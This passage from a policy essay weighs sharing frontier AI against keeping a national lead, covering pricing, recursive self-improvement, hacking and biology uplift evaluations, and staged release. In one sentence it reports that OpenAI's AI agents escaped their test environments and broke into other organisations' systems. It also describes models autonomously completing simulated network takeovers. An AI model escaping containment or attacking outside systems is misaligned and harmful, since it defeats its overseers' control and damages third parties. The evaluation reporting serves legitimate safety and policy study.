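Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve a larger return than other people, and reject only a right to exclusive benefit. They find it hard to explain how one person's labour could oblige everyone else not to use the result, especially when many others contributed to it. This argument is stronger against patents than against secrecy, because a patent can stop a later inventor, such as Palfijn, from using an idea he reached independently, whereas a company that keeps its weights on its own servers asks only that nobody steal them.

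A claim to benefit from AI is different from a claim to control it. A patient who is entitled to a vaccine has no right to decide how the factory is run, and a country could receive reliable AI services without holding the model's weights. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh apply this distinction to technologies that can do great harm as well as good. Developers of such technologies could offer useful services while withholding the knowledge behind them.

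The supplier or its government can cut off users who benefit from AI without controlling it, as Anthropic's customers discovered in June 2026. Long notice periods, or contracts with suppliers in several countries, would reduce this risk without distributing the model weights more widely.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights goes further than Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. Where the English text of the Universal Declaration has "share", the French, Spanish and Russian texts have words meaning "participate". The committee concludes that everyone has a right to take part in science and in decisions about its direction.

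### Training costs and running costs

Someone who accepts all five arguments still has to explain who will pay for the next model. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to train a model, and serving each customer costs $20 a year. If the developer charges $20 a year, 100 million customers would bring in $2 billion, all of which would go to serving them, leaving nothing to pay for the training. With a billion customers, revenue and serving costs would both rise to $20 billion, and the developer would still be $1 billion short.

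Now suppose half of the 100 million customers live in rich countries and would each pay up to $50 a year, while the other half live in poor countries and would each pay up to $25.

| Yearly price | Customers | Left after running costs | Result after one year, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 for everyone | 100 million | Nothing | Loss of $1 billion |
| $25 for everyone | 100 million | $0.5 billion | Loss of $0.5 billion |
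| $50 for everyone | 50 million | $1.5 billion | Profit of $0.5 billion |
| $50 in rich countries, $25 in poor ones | 100 million | $1.75 billion | Profit of $0.75 billion |

If the model earns money for only a year, a developer that charges everyone the same price can stay in business only by setting it too high for poorer customers, even though each of them would pay more than it costs to serve them. Publishing the weights would have much the same effect as charging $20, because other companies could host the model without having paid to train it, and competition would push the price down towards the running cost.

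Once a developer has spent the $1 billion, opening the model would help many people and waste none of the work, so governments will be tempted to demand it. The objection is that a developer who expects this demand has less reason to train the next model.

### What innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in a 2004 working paper that innovators in the American economy after the Second World War captured only 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation, according to Marginal Revolution's *The returns from innovation* (2004). The surplus is roughly the value of innovations to society minus the cost of producing them. Nordhaus extended the analysis to major industries in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) and again found that innovators keep only a tiny fraction.

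The estimate is encouraging for advocates of sharing. Inventors kept inventing even though nearly all the value of past inventions went to other people. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) describes society as paying $2.20 for every $100 of benefit, and repeats Nordhaus's suggestion that innovators may accept so little because they are too optimistic. If so, a somewhat smaller reward might not discourage them much.

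Defenders of developers' profits can use the same number. Marginal Revolution treats it as a sign that people invest too little in new ideas, though the desire for fame partly makes up for this. Suppose a project would cost $1 billion and be worth $10 billion to the world, but would earn its inventor only $900 million. No profit-seeking company would start it, and the world would lose a net benefit of $9 billion. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected a similar shortfall in investment in general-purpose technologies. By this argument, inventors already earn too little, and forcing them to share would prevent more worthwhile projects.

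The estimate is an average over inventions that people did make, so it doesn't show how much invention would change if inventors kept 1% or 5%, which is needed to choose a policy. It also doesn't show how much of the remaining 97.8% reached people outside the United States, which is what matters for a universal claim to the benefits.

### How to pay for the next model

Temporary exclusivity lets an inventor charge more than the running cost. Its great advantage is that customers decide which inventions are useful, so no official has to guess. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights accepts that patents encourage research, but warns that high prices can put essential products out of poor people's reach and that companies neglect problems that promise little profit, such as some diseases of the poor.

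Exclusivity can still be better than secrecy. The Chamberlens tried and failed to get a patent on the forceps in the 1680s, according to *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*, a University of Houston radio series. A modern patent, which requires the inventor to publish the design and lasts about twenty years, would have made the forceps free to copy by about 1710. English readers had no published description until Edmund Chapman's in 1733, according to Phillips's *Men-Midwives of the past*. But the family had profited from the secret for decades before seeking a patent, and an inventor who can easily keep a secret has little reason to accept a time limit.

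Companies that keep their weights on their own servers also lose their exclusivity when competitors catch up. In early 2026, open-weight models caught up after about four months on average. Requiring developers to publish their weights after two years might therefore cost them little, although an old model could take some customers from its successor. The rule would need an exception for models that are still dangerous after two years.

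Charging different prices in rich and poor countries, as in the last row of the table, would serve everyone in the example and earn the developer more. This works only if customers in rich countries cannot buy at the lower price. A company that hosts its own model can check where payments come from, whereas a drug company finds it hard to stop traders from reselling cheap pills. Lower prices would not help people who cannot afford even the running cost. Serving ten million more people who could each pay only $10 a year would require a subsidy of $100 million a year. The developer could also withdraw the discount whenever it stopped being profitable.

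A government or foundation can offer a prize to an inventor who reaches a stated goal, on condition that others may use the result. The committee recommends a related scheme called a market entry reward, which separates the payment for successful research from later sales. Prizes suit narrow problems, such as building a speech recogniser for Chichewa that reaches a given accuracy on recordings from rural clinics. They suit general models less well, because the sponsor has to choose a test in advance and developers may train their models to pass it. The developer also has to raise the $1 billion before winning anything, which favours companies that are already rich.

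Public funding covers the training cost upfront, so the developer can charge only the running cost or publish the weights without making a loss. In the example, the training bill comes to only $10 for each of the 100 million customers. But officials have to choose which projects to fund, and taxpayers pay for the failures. Each government would also prefer another to pay. A shared fund, such as the global fund for AI that Guterres has called for, could divide the bill between countries. A government that pays the whole bill may want to reserve the model for its own citizens and companies.

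## What a country gains by staying ahead

A government that pays for a frontier model and reserves it for its own people gives up whatever foreigners would have paid for it or done with it. Defenders of a frontier lead believe the country gets something more valuable in return. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Washington on 8 September 2026 that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes President Trump saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Neither man explained what the winner would have that others lack. Defenders who give more detail cite profits, military power, influence over rules and suppliers, and faster progress towards the next model.

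### Profits from being first

In leading-sector theory, a country's early monopoly profits pay for the research that keeps it ahead. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include this loop in their model of AI progress in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Better models bring in revenue, which buys the chips and data used to produce still better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens inside AI companies.

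A developer's profits depend on how long it has the market to itself. In the earlier pricing example, the developer that charged rich and poor customers different prices earned $1.75 billion a year above its running costs. It would need almost seven months to recover its $1 billion training bill. In early 2026, open-weight models caught up in about four months on average. In that time, the developer would have recovered only about $580 million. Not all customers would leave immediately when a cheap equivalent appeared, but the developer would have to start cutting its price.

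The profits from a longer lead would therefore help cover its cost. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors currently finance most of the laboratories' spending, so expected profits matter more than current ones. The profits belong to shareholders, some of them foreign, and reach the rest of the country mainly through taxes and wages.

### Military and cyber power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military case for staying ahead in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He has since started an investment fund named after the essays, which gives him a financial stake in the growth he forecast.

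Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument about democracies. In January 2026 he called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September he warned that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could use a lead to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes this passage and objects that it leaves out most of the steps between a better model and a stronger army, such as finding minerals, building factories, training engineers and organising the units that fly the drones. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but wants proponents of staying ahead to say which capability they mean, whether it works outside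 a benchmark, and whether it will outlast the next model release. If an air force takes five years to buy a new drone, starting with a model that is seven months ahead gives it little lasting advantage.

Hacking supports the argument better because an attack needs no factory. Suppose a model finds serious flaws in 1,000 widely used programs, and the rival's model finds them seven months later. In the meantime, the first country can repair its own networks, copy documents from the rival's, and leave hidden ways back in. It will still have those documents after the rival gets an equally good model. A short lead can have lasting effects if the leader is willing to use it aggressively.

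The number of AI workers a country can run may matter more than their quality. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. Even with equally good models, it could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left to deploy (8.5 units against 0.5, where one unit is China's total compute). This supports staying ahead in chips only if companies and the armed forces put all those AI workers to use.

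In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the military value of a lead is a reason not to seek a decisive one. They say a state that saw a rival approaching dominance would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking data centres. They call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but they still want the United States to compete in chips and drones. Six weeks earlier, Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

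The three have since gone in different directions. Hendrycks has defended the deterrence argument against critics who doubt that a state could detect or stop such a project in time. Wang went to Meta to run AI development. Schmidt moved closer to the diffusion side. His August 2025 New York Times essay with Selina Xu argued that Silicon Valley's fixation on superhuman AI was distracting Americans from using existing AI, while China was doing so.

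Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to a lasting advantage. A lead that made an attack more likely could leave the leading country less safe, even if that country would win the conflict.

### Standards and supply chains

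Anthropic also argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. If hospitals and banks everywhere build on one country's systems, they adopt its safety tests, data formats and contract terms, and changing later is expensive. But this influence comes from other people using the systems, so a government that withholds its best models gives foreign customers a reason to adopt someone else's standards. American officials seem aware of this. They hurried to make a counteroffer when the Chinese company Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

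Formal rules depend even less on who has the best model. The OECD adopted non-binding principles for AI in 2019, and by 2024 they had become a baseline that the G20 endorsed. Turbov attributes this kind of influence to hosting the meetings at which others agree on terms. He adds that Southeast Asian countries are building their own security capabilities partly so that no foreign supplier of AI gains leverage over them. The more a leader uses its position to apply pressure, the more reason its customers have to build their own capabilities.

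Control of supply chains gives a country stronger leverage, but this too does not require being at the AI frontier. China restricts exports of the rare earths used in precision-guided missiles and drones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that the American AI boom relies on many data-centre components from China. These inputs give China leverage because buyers cannot replace them quickly. An AI model that a competitor can match within months gives much less leverage, though a sudden cut-off still hurts customers who have no replacement ready.

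### When a lead grows

On the argument so far, a lead is valuable mainly while it lasts. The case for staying ahead is much stronger if a country's current lead increases its future lead. A simple model shows when that happens.

Suppose the leader gains one point on a capability index every month, and the follower reaches each level seven months later. When the leader is at 7, the follower is at 0. A year later they are at 19 and 12, so the gap is still seven points.

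Now suppose better AI also speeds up research. Each month a country gains one point plus 5% of the points it already has.

| | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth, at the start | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| After one year | 19 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| After two years | 31 | 24 | 7 | 7 |
| Growth that rises with capability, at the start | 8 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| After one year | 31 | 16 | 15 | 7 |
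| After two years | 71 | 45 | 26 | 7 |

With feedback, the gap in capability more than triples in two years. The lag in months does not change, because the follower speeds up in the same way when it reaches the same level. China could therefore be "still only seven months behind" while the difference in what the two countries can do grows rapidly.

The lag in months grows only if the leader also moves faster than the follower does at the same level of capability, for instance because it has more chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so research doesn't speed up by the same factor, but the extra compute might make it about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that rate, what takes the leader a year takes the follower almost 23 months. A follower that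 began seven months behind would reach the leader's year-end level nearly 18 months after the leader did.

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The article adds about two months to that estimate because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. It attributes the short lag to "drafting", the way a cyclist saves effort by riding behind another. Chinese laboratories can train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that others have shown to work, and buy training data months later at a fraction of the price.

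The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones. It calculates that this should give them a 13-month lead on past trends, and that distillation shortens the lead by about six and a half months. The evidence on distillation is scarce, and the compute ratio depends heavily on whether one compares countries or laboratories. But the estimate suggests that the lag has been fairly short because copying offsets part of the American advantage in compute. If American companies could prevent copying, the lead might roughly double without any speed-up in American research.

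### How much better the leader's systems must be

A better model can make up for narrower use if it is better by enough. From the formula for the gain from adoption, the leader's economy gains more in proportion to its size when

leader's productivity gain ÷ follower's productivity gain > follower's adoption share ÷ leader's adoption share

In the earlier example, adoption was four times as wide in Country B as in Country A. A's system would have had to raise productivity four times as much as B's for the two countries to gain equally, but it raised productivity only twice as much.

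Suppose the productivity gain from the best available system doubles every year, which is a generous assumption. With a seven-month lead, the leader's best system would yield about 1.5 times the gain of the follower's, enough to offset adoption up to 1.5 times as wide in the follower country. A 14-month lead, roughly what the United States might have if China could not copy, would offset adoption about 2.2 times as wide. If the follower's adoption were four times as wide, the leader would need to be two years ahead to make up for it.

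A gained more in dollars because its economy was four times the size of B's. This difference in size exactly offset B's wider adoption, so A gains more if its system is even slightly better than B's.

Neither comparison includes the military and cyber advantages that only A has. For A to do as well as B in proportion to its size, these would have to be worth another 3% of A's output, or $600 billion a year. That figure may seem low to someone who fears losing a war, but it will seem absurdly high to someone who expects the rival to catch up in months.

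A country can both lead in AI and adopt it widely. The break-even matters when a policy trades one for the other, such as when a government restricts access to a model that its own firms and foreign customers would have used.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The table above rests on the assumption that better AI speeds up research. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to compress a decade of progress in AI algorithms into a year or less. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has been "advancing drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors.

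The companies' own figures show rapidly growing use of AI in their research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI tools rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Spending measures how much AI the researchers used, which may have grown much faster than their results.

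Anthropic has also reported that it found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The two findings are consistent, because if 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. For the pace to double, AI would have to halve the total time, which includes time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more staff or chips. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" because people use the more common term, "recursive self-improvement", for everything from a slight feedback effect to full automation. In their model, more capable AI adds to research effort, which produces more efficient algorithms, and those algorithms make AI more capable. The acceleration sustains itself if each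 improvement leads, through this loop, to a further improvement at least as large.

"Advanced AI as a Global Public Good" measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that a 1% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, and that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The loop would therefore reach the threshold for sustaining itself indefinitely if each extra point raised research effort by 15%, since that would add roughly one more point.

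*Advanced AI as a Global Public Good* estimates how much each point of AI capability raises engineers' productivity by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Studies from around that time had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers said in a company survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, one extra point leads to about 0.6 more, which leads to another 0.35, and so on, for a total of roughly 2.4 points. This loop would more than double a leader's small initial advantage, but it would not make the advantage grow without limit.

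The conclusion that AI is below the threshold depends heavily on the inputs. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Staff also account for only part of the cost of research. If their share is a third, quadrupling their productivity raises total research effort by about 60%, or only 3% a point. However, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and they also list an estimate of ten times, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. The 9% figure would then exceed it.

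The effect may also have grown recently, which the average would not show. Suppose productivity rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first ten points and to 4 times its original level over the last six. The effect would have been about 4% a point at first and then about 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been increasing. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, two of them describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

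It might be hard to tell when the feedback has crossed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number, modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic, to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements build on each other from one generation of AI to the next. As with an epidemic, this can begin before anyone notices faster growth. Progress can also be fast for other reasons, such as more spending on chips, so speed alone is not evidence that the feedback has crossed the threshold.

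Independent tests of AI's research ability have produced less impressive results than the companies' own figures. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. It estimated that each further 1% increase in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. Six AI models then tried to improve an already highly optimised version, with budgets of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. On METR's estimate, people could have made training about 4% faster for $10,000.

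Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. A robot that reaches only the lower branches fills many baskets on the first day, but that is weak evidence of how it will do once those branches are bare. People had already found most of the easy improvements in the training contest, so AI might contribute more in newer areas of research, where more of them remain.

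### A technology that does research

Every technology in Ding's history of diffusion, including the electric motor, needed people to improve it. Many countries shared each invention, and the best adopters gained most. That pattern may no longer hold if AI can do research, because the leader could reach the next invention, and the one after that, before the follower has finished adopting the first. Advocates of diffusion have no past example to show that this won't happen, since no earlier technology could do research by itself.

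A feedback loop above the threshold would behave quite differently from past technologies, even if it had developed gradually from ordinary computer-aided research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that most technologies feed back on themselves to some degree, as when engineers use computers to design better chips. Progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has nevertheless required ever more research effort, because good ideas become harder to find. These examples are one reason to think the break with the past is smaller than it seems, but they show only that feedback below the threshold is normal.

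Automated researchers would also need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a laboratory added a million automated researchers but no chips, their experiments would face very long waits. Some software improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. These constraints may soon stop an acceleration in AI research. While it lasts, though, they favour the country with more chips, which gives the United States another reason to protect its lead in compute.

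A third reply is that AI research may accelerate but the economy will not follow. AI improves most easily at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output elsewhere. Progress in narrow capabilities could accelerate without faster progress in broad ones. A country could then have the world's best automated programmers while its hospitals adopted AI no faster than before. This reply defends the economic argument for diffusion but not the military one, because AI would also improve quickly at hacking.

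The follower also does not have to repeat the leader's research if it can copy the results. It can copy more if the leader releases its models. If a company used its best systems only to build better ones, outsiders would have no outputs to learn from and might fall further behind. The company would also earn nothing from those systems in the meantime, and would need investors willing to wait.

### Time for safety

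Some people defend a lead because it would let them slow down. A developer with no competitor close behind can delay a model until it understands how the model behaves. Aschenbrenner called a healthy lead a buffer that would give the United States room to make AI safe. Amodei has also come to put more emphasis on slowing down. He wrote that the Chinese company DeepSeek's releases in early 2025 made export controls "even more existentially important", as quoted by ChinaTalk. In September 2026 he still wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible, but he also asked the leading companies to slow down, arguing that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

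By Amodei's own reasoning, the lead is too short to provide the year or two he wants. Bauschard reports Amodei's view that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. That lead is seven months, or nine counting unreleased models. If the Chinese projects continued at full speed, the companies would fall three to seventeen months short. Amodei therefore also proposes seeking agreement with authoritarian governments, and wants outside evaluators to work inside each company so that others can verify its promises.

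The ChinaTalk article argues that the United States could slow down for longer than this on its own. Suppose copying American models gives Chinese laboratories six months of progress, and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months. Chinese laboratories would then have older models to learn from, and the true gap might stay the same. Limiting the compute that American companies use for research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. The weak point in this argument is the estimate of how much China copies. If Chinese laboratories depend less on American models than the article assumes, they will keep advancing while American companies wait.

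Parrack adds that going more slowly may delay progress only a little. By October 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back weeks to months. Some of this delay came after its AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. More careful development might have avoided part of the delay. Extra time would also let companies protect their models from theft. Without that protection, China could steal the models and gain much of the lead overnight.

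A lead of the same length becomes less useful for safety as AI progress accelerates. In the model with feedback, the leader can always wait seven months before the follower catches up. The new capability it has to understand in that time grows from 8 points at the start to 26 two years later. This may not matter if safety research speeds up as much as the rest of AI research, but testing how people and institutions cope with a new system is hard to automate.

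The lead also belongs to several competing companies. Suppose three American laboratories are each a month apart, and all are at least seven months ahead of China. If the first pauses for seven months, the second catches up after one month and takes its customers. How long each company can wait depends on its nearest competitor, so the national lead gives none of them much time unless they all pause together. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, but says that some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need government support. Trump has opposed calls to slow down, arguing that the United States must not lose its lead.

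Companies have often used the race with China to argue against rules that would slow them. Transformer traces this back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. Companies could make the same argument against any proposal to use the lead for safety work, however large the lead becomes. Amodei, who runs one of the companies in the race, has written that AI companies are the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centres, the models and the expertise.

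## What wide access does to security

Only a few companies and governments can train a frontier model, but anyone with suitable computers can run one whose weights are public, including criminal gangs and terrorist groups. The security objection to sharing AI is mostly about these groups.

### The misuse objection

A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software finds the same flaws whoever runs it. The hospital's technicians would use the results to repair the system, while a gang would use them to break in and demand a ransom. The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, block them and close the gang's account. After publishing the weights, it can do none of this, and it cannot recall the model if it proves more dangerous than the tests suggested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, calls the resulting risk of misuse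 "persistent and irreversible" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

AISI also acknowledges that open weights offer privacy and reliability, and that some safety research, including its own, needs them. Nobody can withdraw open weights, which is why a ministry that fears a sudden cut-off wants them and why security officials fear them.

Defence against hackers is also partly a weakest-link good, meaning that it depends in part on the least careful user. If 1,000 hospitals run the same records program and 95% promptly install a security patch, an attacker with an automated tool can still choose from the other 50, and can use a hacked hospital to reach others connected to it. A country can therefore suffer from carelessness in other countries.

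How much wide access affects security depends on what a model lets people do that they could not do before. The evidence on this differs greatly between hacking and biology.

### Simulated attacks on a network

In AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulation that no model had solved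 before.

The simulated attacks are easier than many real ones. The model starts with access to a network that nobody is defending, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended organisations on its own, but AISI cannot say whether it could break into well-defended ones.

AISI also measures the length of hacking task that models complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take an expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, too few to measure the newest models well.

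In July AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On short tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulation, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best hacking model of its time. V4-Pro therefore trailed by at least seven months on that test, so the published range slightly understates its lag. AISI gives the simulations less weight than the short tasks because it has so few simulations.

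The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards did little to hinder the tests.

These lags are between open models and closed ones from before Mythos, and AISI warns that they don't predict how soon an open model will match Mythos. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests matching Mythos may take longer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

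### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best experiment on biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found much less effect. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off. On the main measure, completing three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

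Nine successes are too few to show that AI had no effect. The 95% confidence interval ranges from a reduction in the success rate of about three-quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Pooling all five tasks in the study gives a more sensitive estimate. On a typical task, people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed as those without it, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also tended to get further before failing. Yet both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if much of the difficulty lay in skills that are easier to learn by watching.

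AI made a much larger difference on biology problems that people could solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. The two studies are compatible, since a model can supply knowledge much more easily than manual skill. Hacking needs no manual skill, so good results in computer tests are more worrying for hacking than for biology.

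The laboratory trial is good evidence that a model's high scores on biology tests do not prove a novice could use it to make a weapon. It is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are more than a year newer than those it tested. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models built for biology make fewer errors, people may get better at using AI, and extra tools could make it more helpful. They provided the laboratory and materials, so the trial does not show whether a novice could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study but had no authority over its design.

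### What defenders can do with the delay

In their strategy paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed deterring rival states. They also called for keeping dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts the danger but argues that an indefinite effort to stop such models from spreading would fail.

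Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that governments can control the frontier more easily than they can control a fixed capability. Training the most capable model takes a huge cluster of chips, which a government can find and regulate. But the cost of reproducing any particular capability falls quickly once someone has achieved it. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

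She proposes treating the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could prepare for hacking by training the operators of power and water systems, building the newest AI into defensive software and planning how to recover from a major attack. They could prepare for biological threats by screening orders for key materials, stockpiling protective equipment and improving vaccines and disease monitoring. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments to treat such preparation as a complement to restricting what models can do.

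A timeline shows how much the length of the buffer matters. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If an open model matched it four to seven months later, attackers would have it between early August and early November. Suppose a software company needs two months to confirm and repair the serious flaws that Mythos finds, and its customers take another three months to install the repairs. The period of exposure is then:

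months before defenders get access + months to repair − lag in months

| When defenders get access | If the lag is four months | If the lag is seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Exposed for one month | Finished two months early |
| 2 June, two months later | Exposed for three months | Finished just in time |
| 6 October, six months later | Exposed for seven months | Exposed for four months |

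The dates are when Anthropic began or widened access to Mythos models. Kimi K3's results suggest that the four-month case was too pessimistic. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or 8 to 14 months after it announced Mythos. If the lag were eight months, defenders who started in October would still be exposed for three months.

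Repairing flaws a month faster protects people as well as delaying a model's release by another month, and it doesn't require keeping the model from anyone. Mythos Preview's first 50 or so users found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing them is now the bottleneck.

Toner supports modest delays in releasing dangerous capabilities and wants better forecasts so that defenders can start earlier. She admits that the buffer could be too short, especially if AI advances quickly and several threats arrive at once. It might not help at all against AI systems that escape human control, a danger people have no experience adapting to.

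### Staged release in 2026

Staged release gives defenders a head start by opening a new capability to a few vetted users first. Anthropic began a staged release in April with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to companies and foundations that maintain important software. The outside launch partners, including Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, were all American.

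On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, though most of the world's countries were still left out. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

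A week later, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. As late as 2 June, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. Outsiders could not tell from this whether the company had finished the safeguards that week or lowered its standard.

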